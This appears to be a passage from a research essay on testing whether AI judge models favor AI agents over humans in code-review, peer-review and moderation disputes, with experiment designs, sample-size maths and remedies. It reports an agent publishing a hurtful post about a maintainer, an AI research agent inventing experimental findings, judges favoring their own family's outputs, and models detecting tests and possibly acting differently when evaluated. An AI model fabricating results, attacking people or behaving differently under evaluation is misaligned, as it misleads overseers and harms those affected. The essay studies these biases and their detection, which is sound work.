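Acceptance rates also depend on the type of work. Projects accepted 92% of Codex's changes to documentation, and accepted maintenance work from agents more readily than new features and bug fixes. If humans and agents take on different tasks, their acceptance rates will differ even if review is completely fair.

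Humans and agents also tend to get different reviewers. In repositories that took work from both, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that humans alone reviewed 25.21% of the reviewed pull requests written by humans, but just 8.08% of those written by agents. About 26% of the comments people left on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A gap in acceptance could therefore come from who reviewed the work, or from reviewers steering an agent through repeated attempts.

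Even a comparison limited to similar tasks and reviewers would need a measure of which changes deserved to be accepted. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Projects merged 57% of the attempts they had decided on, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections.

The researchers then ran some of the changes themselves. Maintainers had evidently merged some that didn't work and rejected some that did. Of 23 rejected changes that came with a measured improvement, only six delivered it. Of 30 merged changes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the merged changes also altered how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover, which is what the hypothetical maintainer feared for dates before 1970. Qi and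 colleagues chose the rejected and merged changes in different ways, so the two success rates aren't strictly comparable.

Acceptance depended heavily on the agent's record in the repository. Projects merged 70% of changes from agents with a good record there, compared with 31% to 37% from agents without one. The content of the change, its description and its tests did little to explain the outcome. A maintainer may be right to trust an agent that has done well before, but a judge model that learned from past decisions could learn to rely on reputation too, which would put newcomers, human or AI, at a disadvantage.

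*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed practitioners, who said that when they remained uncertain about a pull request, they were more likely to withhold approval if an AI had written it. Their technical reasons for stopping a review were much the same for AI and human authors. This suggests that part of the gap in acceptance comes from holding AI-authored work to a higher standard of proof, but the survey relied on respondents' own accounts of their reviews.

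### Peer review

Research papers are a useful test because both authors and reviewers use language models, and many papers have human reviews for comparison. The results show two different ways an apparent preference for AI authors can arise.

*LLM-REVal* simulated submissions to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and found that model reviewers usually preferred AI-written papers. An AI research agent wrote papers on the same topics as 100 human ones, and an AI reviewer scored both sets without being told who had written them. The reviewer accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94 out of ten, but the cutoff for acceptance was 6, so the small gap in scores had a large effect on acceptance.

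The agent had predicted the results of its experiments because running them would have taken too long. The AI reviewer therefore gave higher scores to papers with invented findings. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the AI reviewer's scores, they chose the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. These were extreme cases, so people and the AI reviewer may disagree less about ordinary papers.

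In a second experiment, a model polished 40% of the text in a group of human-written papers without changing their content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase of 0.25 points is almost as large as the gap between AI-written and human-written papers in the main experiment, and it is strong evidence that the wording affected the scores.

The AI reviewer also tended to give human-written papers lower scores when their abstracts used more negative words, such as words about risks and limitations. AI-written papers with more of these words tended to get higher scores, perhaps because they framed the problems more positively. This could matter in a code dispute, where the maintainer's job is to point out what is wrong with a change. But the pattern is only a correlation, and the human papers on critical topics differed from the others in more than tone.

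In a large study of conference reviews, Sharma, Joachims and Dean traced an apparent favoritism toward AI-assisted papers to leniency toward weak ones. Reviewers who used a language model rated papers more highly than other reviewers did. At ICLR, the difference was 0.25 points for papers that showed little sign of AI help and 0.63 for papers that showed more, a gap of 0.38. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, the differences were 0.24 and 0.34, and the remaining gap of 0.10 was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

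When GPT-4o wrote reviews on its own, it gave almost every paper a score between 6 and 7. Such uniform scores can look like favoritism. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5, while people give strong papers 6.5 and weak ones 4. If half of the human-written papers are weak, the model will rate that group 1.25 points higher than people do. If 80% of the AI-assisted papers are weak, it will rate that group 2 points higher than people do. The model appears to favor AI-assisted work by 0.75 points even though it ignores authorship.

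A judge of code disputes could also appear biased toward agents when it is only lenient. If agents submitted more weak appeals than humans did, a judge that accepted too many weak appeals would help agents more.

Leniency can also depend on the task. GPT-4o was too generous as a reviewer, but when it had to recommend acceptance or rejection based on other people's reviews, it recommended accepting only 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107. A test of how a model scores individual submissions may therefore poorly predict how it rules on appeals.

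Only one of these studies showed reviewers who the authors were. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) used more than 1,000 economics papers and found that three of four models favored well-known authors. All four favored authors from prominent institutions such as MIT, even when the papers were of the same quality. The study compared more and less prestigious humans, so it doesn't show whether models would prefer a human author to an AI. But it suggests that models could favor a maintainer with a strong reputation over an unknown agent, or an agent from a famous company over an unknown human.

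### Moderation

No experiment published up to early December 2026 appears to have tested whether a model moderates the same post differently when its author is labeled a person or a bot. The closest evidence is from related tasks. In an experiment by Martorell and colleagues, models refused more requests from users who said they were AI agents, but refusing to help a user is different from removing a post or ruling on a complaint about one.

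The agent's post about Shambaugh shows why the question is hard. If he had reported it and a model had handled the complaint, the model would have had to decide whether the post was fair criticism or harassment. The post would have been just as hurtful if a human had written it. But a platform might ban automated accounts or require them to identify themselves, and then the ruling could properly depend on whether the author was an AI.

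The Reddit study suggests that the target's identity could matter too, because the models it tested judged the same conduct more harshly when it affected a woman. A model moderating a dispute might similarly be stricter about an attack on a human than about the same attack on an AI agent, which many people would consider reasonable because the human can be hurt. The model could then judge an agent that insults a maintainer more harshly than a maintainer who insults an agent, even if it doesn't generally treat either one as more likely to be right.

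## How to test the bias directly in disputes

The most direct test is to have a judge model rule on the same dispute twice, with one party labeled "human" the first time and "AI" the second. The verdicts would be cheap to collect. In his second label experiment, Popov collected 25,920 scores from three frontier models for $47.66. Case files with longer arguments would cost more, but most of the work would be writing fair disputes.

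### One dispute in 36 versions

The code dispute between the author of the change and its reviewer can serve as the template. A matching moderation appeal would test whether the result holds outside code. In the appeal case, an author posts on the project's forum, a moderator removes the post for quoting a private message, and the author appeals.

In each dispute, one side is the test party, whose label changes between versions. Its opponent has the label "human" whenever the test party has a label. The experiment crosses four factors:

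| Factor | Values | In the code dispute | In the moderation appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | AI, human, none | The test party's description in the case file | The same |
| Writing | Human-written, model-written | The wording of the test party's statement | The same |
| Role | Author, reviewer | The test party submitted the function or rejected it | The test party wrote the post or removed it |
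| Merit | Test party right, opponent right, unclear | The function handles old dates, fails on them, or works but duplicates some code | The post quotes a public message, a private one, or one from a channel with unclear rules |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 versions of each dispute. The difference in win rates between the "AI" and "human" versions measures the bias. Changing only one party's label avoids the ambiguity of swapping both labels.

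The versions in which neither party is labeled measure the text effect, but they are a poor baseline for the label effect. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may assume unlabeled participants are human, and in Popov's experiments a file with a person's name usually scored higher than one with no name.

Unlike matplotlib's, the project's rules should not mention whether contributors are human.

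Small wording errors can also ruin a matched pair. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) is a protocol for testing whether models treat Iraq's social groups alike. On review, 24 of its first 25 groups of matched prompts failed at least one check. Some prompts revealed what the test was measuring, and some word swaps broke the Arabic grammar. Similarly, in a dispute over code, an appeal that mentions a sleepless night would not make sense if its writer were labeled "AI".

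Researchers could base the test disputes on real ones. *VeeReview* (2026) describes AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by agents, and compares a sample of these with matched pull requests by humans. Researchers could choose a rejected pull request and add or remove a fault, so that they know which side is right.

People should judge some of the same disputes. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, three with planted bugs, while the author's seniority and stated use of AI varied at random. Saying that the author was senior raised ratings of the code by 0.15 and of the author by 0.18 on standardized scales, but saying that the author had used AI had no detectable effect.

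That result may not apply to agents, because every author in the experiment was a human who had or hadn't used AI. We also don't know how many engineers noticed the label. They mentioned AI in 12% of their written feedback when the author had used it and in 3% when the author hadn't. An experiment with judge models can check whether the judge noticed the labels by asking it after the verdict whether it thought each party was a human or an AI agent. The answer matters because Wang and colleagues found that an agent's even treatment of humans depended on its believing that they were human.

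### What each comparison rules out

| Possible confound | Versions that remove it or expose it |
|---|---|
| Polish and length | The same statement under "AI" and "human"; for the text effect, unlabeled statements of equal length that make the same points |
| Who speaks first | The same order under both labels, with the test party first in half of the disputes |
| Deference to reviewers | The test party as author in half of the disputes and as reviewer in the other half |
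| Real differences in error rates | The same code under both labels, with conclusive evidence about who is right |
| Prestige in the label | The same track record for "AI" and "human", plus versions that change only the record |
| Protectiveness toward humans | Versions that label only one party |
| Noticing the test | A measure of suspicion for every version, and a second analysis of the least suspicious cases |

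Differences in polish can't explain a label effect, but they are harder to control for when measuring the effect of the text itself. *BiasScope* (2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B favored elaborate answers even when the extra detail added nothing. In simulated job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models preferred confident answers to hedged ones of equal quality. The human-written and model-written statements should therefore match in length and confidence.

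The appeals should also claim the same checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some with an account of how the recommender had checked its work. As the account grew more detailed, three of the models rejected more correct recommendations, and in the worst case wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. An appeal could therefore lose because it lists every test the agent ran, whatever its style. It would be useful to run the unmatched originals too, since in practice agents may well write longer appeals with more claims.

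Varying the roles keeps deference to reviewers from being mistaken for a bias toward humans or agents. If agents always appealed and humans always reviewed, a judge that usually upheld the reviewer would seem to favor humans. The judge may also favor whoever gives it instructions. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models and found that they served their supervisor's interests even when told to be objective. So the instructions should come from the same neutral body, such as an appeals panel, in every version.

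A single phrase that signals prestige can change a model's judgment. In a job recruitment test in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), cues such as "Recommended by CEO" lowered models' accuracy by 5.5% to 42%. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), coding agents gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models, even though the same model wrote all the answers. The labels for the two parties should therefore include the same record, such as "an AI agent with four accepted changes" and "a human contributor with four accepted changes".

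Equal records also give the judge less reason to treat the label as evidence about quality. Without them it might have some reason to, since Qi and colleagues found that, among pull requests reviewed by the same maintainers, someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the humans'. The clear disputes then show whether the label affects the judge's decisions even when it is no longer useful evidence.

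Protectiveness toward humans is the hardest to isolate, because penalizing the agent and protecting the human lead to the same verdict. Labeling only one party can help separate the two motives. A judge that distrusts agents should rule less often for a party labeled "AI" even if its opponent has no label, while a judge that protects humans should rule more often for a party labeled "human" against an unlabeled opponent. The second comparison fails if the judge assumes that the unlabeled party is also human, so researchers need to ask the judge who it thought the parties were.

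### Teams and shared models

A judge might favor agents because it sees them as teammates, or because they are AIs. To separate these explanations, an additional arm would tell the judge that it belongs to Group Green, then place the test party in Group Green or Group Blue. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' allocation task, each group would include both AIs and humans:

- If the judge favors Green parties equally whether they are human or AI, it is favoring its team.
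- If it favors AIs equally in both groups, team membership isn't the reason.
- If it favors AIs only in Group Green, the effect depends on both.

The last result would matter for companies whose agents work together. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training several agents together could strengthen favoritism toward AIs, because it rewards the agents for collaborating.

Another arm would vary whether the agent runs on the same model as the judge. It needs to vary the model that wrote the statement separately from the model named in the case file, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found that even a false label can change a judge's scores.

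The name of the company that made the AI agent may also matter. Betley and colleagues found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 than to answers attributed to GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly gave no sign that the names had affected their grades, so researchers should look for bias in the verdicts rather than in the judges' explanations.

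### Separating accuracy from a lean

A label could make a judge favor one side, or it could make the judge worse at telling who is right. Both can lower accuracy by the same amount. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates them with two measures. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

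For disputes, H is the share of cases in which the judge rules for the test party when that party is right, and F is the same share when the opponent is right. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. A negative c means the judge leans toward the test party, and a positive c means the judge leans toward the opponent.

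The verdicts below are invented. Two judges each decide 200 disputes under both labels, and the test party is right in 100 of them. The judges do equally well when the label is "human".

| Invented verdicts | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either judge, label "human" | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Judge A, label "AI" | 94 of 100 | 46 of 100 | 74% | 1.66 | −0.73 |
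| Judge B, label "AI" | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 74% | 1.29 | 0.00 |

The label "AI" lowers both judges' accuracy from 80% to 74%. Judge A can still tell who is right almost as well as before, but it now leans toward the agent. The agent's overall win rate rises from 50% to 70%, and it wins 26 more of the disputes it should lose. Judge B gets worse at telling who is right but favors neither side, so the agent's win rate stays at 50%.

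The win rates show this difference only because each side is right equally often. If the test party were right in 90% of the disputes, its win rate with Judge B would fall from 74% to 69.2% when its label changed to "AI". That would look like a bias of almost five points against agents, even though the judge doesn't lean toward either side.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of shift in real models. As the accounts of checking grew more detailed, the five models' combined accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while c moved from −0.94 to −1.58, further toward rejection. The models still caught nearly every error but rejected more correct work.

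The clear disputes must be hard enough that the judge makes some mistakes. If it decides every one correctly, they can't show whether the label weakens its judgment. A judge can also be unaffected by the label for a bad reason, such as always upholding the reviewer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore never reports how steady a judge is under irrelevant changes without also reporting how well it responds to relevant ones. In this experiment, the judge should change its verdict when the function starts failing on old dates.

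Unclear disputes have no right answer, so d′ and c don't apply to them. Researchers can measure only how much the label changes the win rate in these disputes.

### How many disputes

Because each dispute gets a verdict under both labels, only the verdicts that change reveal a label effect. McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, checks whether more of the changes go in one direction than chance would explain. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula from Connor (1987) for the number of pairs:

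n = [1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − δ²)]² / δ²

Here p is the share of verdicts that change, and δ is the net shift toward one side. The value 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 sets 80% power, meaning the test would detect a real shift of size δ 80% of the time.

Suppose 20% of verdicts change and the net shift toward the agent is five points, so 12.5% change in the agent's favor and 7.5% against it. Then:

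n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.1975]² / 0.0025 ≈ 626

The experiment therefore needs about 626 disputes. Around 125 verdicts would change, 78 toward the agent and 47 away from it.

| Net shift | Verdicts that change | Disputes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 20% | 3,923 |
| 5 points | 10% | 312 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 |
| 5 points | 30% | 940 |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |

The test needs more disputes if the judge is inconsistent, because random changes in its verdicts hide the effect of the label. Position bias can also increase the number needed. If presentation order settled 40% of disputes, the median that Żatuchin found in the PNAS data, a five-point shift in the rest would be only three points overall. In that case, 12% of verdicts would change instead of 20%, and the experiment would need about 1,045 disputes.

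Researchers usually can't predict how many verdicts will change. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution developed for a trial of glaucoma surgery. Partway through, researchers count how many verdicts changed, without looking at which way, and adjust the sample size. This doesn't increase the risk of a false positive. If 30 of the first 100 verdicts changed, the target sample size would rise from 626 to 940.

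*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that some common sample-size calculators give the number needed in each of two separate groups. Users who then adjust that figure for the correlation between paired verdicts get about half the correct number. Here, that would be roughly 310 disputes, and the test would miss a real five-point shift about half the time. The choice of test matters less, but *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the mid-p version detects real differences more often than the exact conditional version.

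The 626 disputes are enough for only one comparison, averaged over roles, kinds of writing and levels of merit. Detecting the same shift at each of the three levels of merit would take 626 disputes per level, or 1,878 in total. Showing that the label effect is five points larger in unclear disputes than in clear ones would take about 1,250 disputes of each kind, if 20% of verdicts changed in each.

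The disputes also need to differ from one another. Ten versions of the date function with different variable names provide much less information than ten separate disputes. In one of Alseelawi and Aljumaily's calculations, two pairs share each template and their results have a correlation of 0.3, which multiplies the required number of pairs by 1.3. The code dispute would then need 814 pairs instead of 626. With ten pairs per template and the same correlation, the factor would be 3.7, and the code dispute would need about 2,300 pairs.

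Asking the judge about the same dispute many times doesn't solve this problem. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, less than a fifth of the label-related variation that Popov measured was consistent across texts. The rest depended on the text, so a precise result for one document could be a poor guide to the next.

### Why one model isn't enough

Testing one judge on thousands of disputes would still show only how that judge behaves. Repeated answers from a model vary because it picks its words partly at random, so a hundred runs of GPT-6.1 Sol are still answers from one judge. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against treating this variation as if it came from differences within a population.

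Suppose the true label bias varies between models with a standard deviation of six points. Even if researchers measured the bias of six models perfectly, the 95% interval for the average bias would extend 6.3 points on either side of the estimate. With 24 models, it would extend about 2.5 points. Testing more disputes wouldn't narrow either interval, which is why Żatuchin recommends adding models rather than trials.

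*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treated its six models as a sample from a larger population, and noted that six models gave a very imprecise estimate of how much models differ. The analysis also assumes the models are independent. Several versions of Claude may share training data and methods, so they provide less information than the same number of models from different companies.

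A project choosing a judge can test the model it plans to use, with its own instructions and software, so it doesn't need to know how the average model behaves. It can repeat the test when the model changes.

### When the judge notices the test

A judge that recognizes a fairness test might treat humans and AIs equally during the test but not afterward. Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked them about the source of each one. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5.

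It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes models' behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed models' internal signals of being tested and found that safety-related behavior shifted, though in different directions for different models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested from models' reasoning and found small effects at most.

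Hiring experiments suggest that an artificial test can miss a bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four open models showed less than two points of bias in a simple setup. With more realistic company details, interview rates differed by up to 15 points between groups, depending on the model, context and instructions. The details may have made the setup harder to recognize as a test, but they may also have changed how the models interpreted the employer's preferences.

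Awareness of being tested would be a particular problem if one label made judges more suspicious than the other. A case file that stresses that one party is an AI might look like a test of AI bias, while the "human" version looks like ordinary work. Researchers therefore need to measure suspicion separately for each label. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) took a similar approach in studying how models respond to hints about a user's preferences. It counted how often models' reasoning mentioned a test in each condition. The rate was below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models, and the main result persisted when the analysis was repeated without the flagged cases.

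Counting how often models mention being tested will miss models that notice a test without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from real use in all six models it examined. When researchers can't inspect a model's internals, they can ask it directly, for example with the 20 questions in Li and colleagues' benchmark. One is whether a subtly incorrect answer would be likely to harm anyone in the real world. Researchers should ask in a separate session after the verdict, so that the questions can't influence it. They should also choose the questions separately for each model, because a fixed set can make some models seem less aware than they are.

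If the label effect is similar in the cases that look most and least like tests, evaluation awareness is a less likely explanation, though still possible, because a model might hide its suspicion or answer wrongly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes evaluation awareness as a blind spot of all behavioral tests, one that its own method measures but does not remove.

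The prestige versions also help check whether the test can detect the effects of how a party is described. If a better track record changes close verdicts but the label "AI" doesn't, the test can detect at least some of these effects. A model might still correct for AI bias more than for reputation bias, since a case file that mentions AI makes it easier to guess what the researchers are studying.

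The most realistic option would be to run the judge on copies of genuine appeals, through the project's usual software. Researchers would not use its verdicts, so a wrong one would not deny anyone a fair hearing. They would need the parties' permission and would have to remove details that contradicted the new labels.

### What the results would mean

Before the experiment, researchers should decide the largest effect they would treat as unimportant. With 626 disputes and 20% of verdicts changing, the 95% interval around a measured shift of zero would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points. That would rule out a five-point bias but not a two-point one.

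| Conclusion | Same statement: "AI" compared with "human" | No labels: model-written compared with human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI bias | The test party wins more often as an AI | Either result |
| Pro-human bias | The test party wins less often as an AI | Either result |
| Pure text effect | Any difference is too small to matter | Model-written statements win more often |
| No bias | Any difference is too small to matter | Any difference is too small to matter |

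A general pro-AI bias should appear whether the agent is the author or the reviewer, and in both code and moderation. If the label helps the agent only when it is the reviewer, the judge may just trust AI reviewers more. A bias should also move c toward the agent in clear disputes. If c shifts only in unclear disputes, the judge may be using the label as evidence because it has little other evidence, though people could still lose disputes they should have won.

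A pure text effect counts as AI–AI bias only if the judge model favors the model-written statements more strongly than the human judges do.

If model-written prose raises an agent's win rate by six points and the label "AI" lowers it by six, a study that compared only ordinary agents with ordinary humans would find no difference. But an agent that hid its identity would gain six points, and a human who wrote her own appeal would lose six if the judge mistook her for an AI.

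## Ways to reduce the bias

A remedy for one of these effects may do nothing for another. Hiding the parties' identities removes the label "AI agent" but leaves the agent's polished prose in the file. Switching to another company's model as judge helps only if the original judge favors its own company's models. Nobody appears to have tested any remedy on disputes between a human and an AI agent, so the results below come from tests on résumés, quiz answers, short programs and similar material.

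### Hiding the parties' identities

The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias* (2025), a press release about Germani and Spitale's experiment, gives four pieces of advice for people who use models as judges. The first is to remove all information about a text's author, so that an author label can't affect the verdict.

Removing the label may still leave clues to who wrote what. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the models only picked story elements from a fixed list, so their writing style couldn't identify them. A simple classifier still identified which of the ten models had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Choices of content alone can therefore identify an author, though the judges may not have used these clues. In a code dispute, the kinds of objections a party raises could be a similar clue.

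A fair judge may also need some of the hidden information. If the new date function later breaks someone's program, the project may reasonably want to know who will fix it. Under a rule like matplotlib's, the author's identity can settle the case. A project could split the decision by having the judge rule on the code without knowing who wrote it, then having a person or a fixed rule check whether the contributor meets the project's requirements. If responsibility for maintenance affects the merits, the case file could state that a named person will maintain the change without saying whether that person wrote it.

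The second step needs a reliable record of who is human. Wang and colleagues propose keeping this information in protected fields, which the software checks at the start of each session and restores if they have changed unexpectedly. They also propose screening the notes an agent saves for later. The software can mark unverified claims about someone's identity as uncertain or keep the agent from relying on them.

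They tested a minimal prototype of the safeguards in their point-sharing task, with agents that had been misled about whether the other group was human. The safeguards raised the agents' average column from 6.02 to 6.89 in the double-penalty table, from 2.88 to 6.96 in the equal-penalty table and from 2.22 to 6.70 in the half-penalty table. These averages are close to the equal split at column 7, and no significant favoritism remained. In the equal-penalty table, the human's share rose from about 8 of the 24 points to about 12.

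This was a small test, and the safeguards would preserve an entry that was false from the start, such as an agent registered as a human. Even when identity is verified, the label can bias a judge, so it is better to keep the record out of the file the judge reads.

### Rewriting both sides in one style

A project could reduce the text effect by having a model rewrite both parties' statements in the same style. Żatuchin writes that this cut self-preference by a third to a half in *Beyond the Surface*, though the four examples in that paper show reductions of 30% to 61%.

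In that experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers to everyday requests in an "attractive" or a humorous style. The bias is how often a judge chose its own answer minus how often a reference panel of other models chose that answer.

| Judge | New style | Bias before, in points | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
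| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

Some of these changes look larger as percentages than as counts. The test used 500 requests, so the drop for Llama 3.1 70B is about ten verdicts. Models wrote both answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much rewriting would help a human. It might help more, because human and model prose probably differ more than the prose of two models.

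In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that rewriting can also backfire. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers, then looked at cases in which a judge had to choose between its own wrong answer and another model's right one.

Replacing two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the right answer. For four additional judges, accuracy in these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Human raters found no difference in quality between the original and altered answers, so the judges seem to have been reacting to familiar wording. The bias was still large, though. Mistral Small chose the right answer only 33.5% of the time after the change, up from 26.8%.

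Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so both answers were in the judge's style. The bias grew, though they had expected it to shrink further. They concluded that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was its own wrong answer. Rewriting therefore can't correct a mistake that the judge shares with the agent. For example, if both overlook the problem with dates before 1970, the agent may win however its appeal is worded.

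Restyling code had more consistent results. After an outside model rewrote programs without changing their output on the available tests, Llama 3.3 70B chose a rival's correct program over its own faulty one more often with five of the six rivals, and as often as before with the sixth. With GPT-4o as the rival, the rate rose from 39% to 50%. Llama 3.1 70B chose the rival's correct program more often with three rivals and as often as before with the other three.

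In a dispute, a rewrite could change the argument as well as the style. The maintainer only suspects that the function mishandles old dates, and a model might turn her suspicion into a firm claim or leave it out. *Beyond the Surface* checked that rewriting preserved meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, but this check would probably miss the loss of a single qualification. It would be safer to use a rewriting model unrelated to the judge or the agent, and to let both parties correct the result.

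### Instructions and rubrics

Telling the judge to ignore authorship takes less work than rewriting. *AI Self Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* tested an instruction to focus only on the quality of each résumé's content and not consider or infer whether a human or an AI wrote it. It also tested having two small models vote alongside the judge. The table shows how strongly each judge favored its own summaries over human ones, after adjusting for quality.

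| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With two extra voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction reduced the bias by 62% for Llama but only 26% for GPT-4o and 17% for DeepSeek. Adding it takes almost no effort, so it is worth including, but a project would have to measure how well it works on the judge model the project uses.

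Germani and Spitale recommend a rubric in which the judge scores a text separately on evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, and briefly explains each score. The press release reports no test of this advice. Scoring clarity could even make the text effect worse, because the judge may directly reward the agent's fluent prose.

Rubrics don't reliably remove label effects. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges scored work on four literary criteria, including originality and coherence. On every criterion, they gave the same kind of work 0.29 to 0.57 points more on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Literary criteria leave more room for taste than narrow factual questions do.

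In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to use such narrow questions. They had 21 models compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and level of detail, and pick an overall winner. Even when two models picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the quality-by-quality comparisons. Much of their disagreement therefore came from how much weight they gave each quality.

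The researchers kept the models' comparisons but replaced the models' implicit weights with weights fitted to a set of reference verdicts. This raised average agreement with new reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%. For three of the four judges tested, using fitted weights for six qualities worked better than listing the same qualities in a rubric. For the fourth, the two methods worked about equally well.

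A library project could similarly ask the judge separate questions about speed, errors and duplicated code, then combine the answers with weights chosen in advance. The agent's style would have less influence on the overall verdict, but it could still affect the individual answers, which can be unreliable on the points that matter most. When Cao and colleagues' judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The study also measured agreement with reference verdicts rather than favoritism toward AI, and weights fitted to biased verdicts would reproduce the bias.

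### Mixed panels

Adding two voters reduced the bias in the résumé study by 60% to 71%, more than the instruction did. The extra voters were small Llama models that showed little self-preference, perhaps partly because they were poor judges. If both had voted by flipping a coin, they would have overruled the main judge a quarter of the time. That would have halved the measured bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, but it would also have reduced accuracy from 90% to 70% for a judge that was right 90% of the time on its own. The real voters reduced the bias somewhat more than coin flips would have, but a smaller bias doesn't show that the panel made better decisions.

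A panel of capable models from different developers is a better way to reduce favoritism toward one company's models. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges gave models from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support on average than other judges did. In a panel that averages the support of three judges, one judge from the agent's family would add only about two points. Even so, panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

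The project can't balance a panel in the same way when one party is human, because the human has no model family to draw judges from. It would instead have to keep every model from the agent's developer off the panel.

A mixed panel doesn't reduce a bias that all its members share, and majority voting can amplify it. If five judges each independently chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% of the time, the lowest rate in the PNAS study, the majority would choose them about 92% of the time. If the judges all reacted to the same features and always agreed, the rate would stay at 77%, the same as for a single judge.

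*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same group of agents can shrink or spread a bias, depending on how many of its members have it. The agents predicted which of 395 students would pass mathematics. In some runs, the researchers secretly told agents to favor female students in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in predicted failures among female students to the rise among male students.

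In the simplest group, one agent described patterns in the data and another made the predictions. Biasing only the predicting agent shifted the results by an average of 20.5 points across five models. The researchers then added an ordinary statistical model and a third agent as a judge. If the predicting agent and the statistical model agreed, the group used the statistical model's prediction, and if they disagreed, the judge decided. The same biased agent then shifted the results by only 5.4 points.

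The protection weakened when the researchers biased all three agents:

| Model | Each agent biased alone, effects added up | All three biased together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a group's bias can exceed the sum of its members' biases. This held for only two of the five models here, and the difference for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance. But with all five, biasing the whole group had a larger effect than biasing any one agent.

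The researchers planted a gender bias and had the agents work in sequence rather than vote, so the figures don't apply to disputes. The statistical model is the most useful part of the design because it didn't share the agents' bias. In the code dispute, testing the function on a large set of old dates could provide a similar check. If the function fails on them, the verdict should not depend on how many judges like the agent's writing.

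### Steering and training the judge

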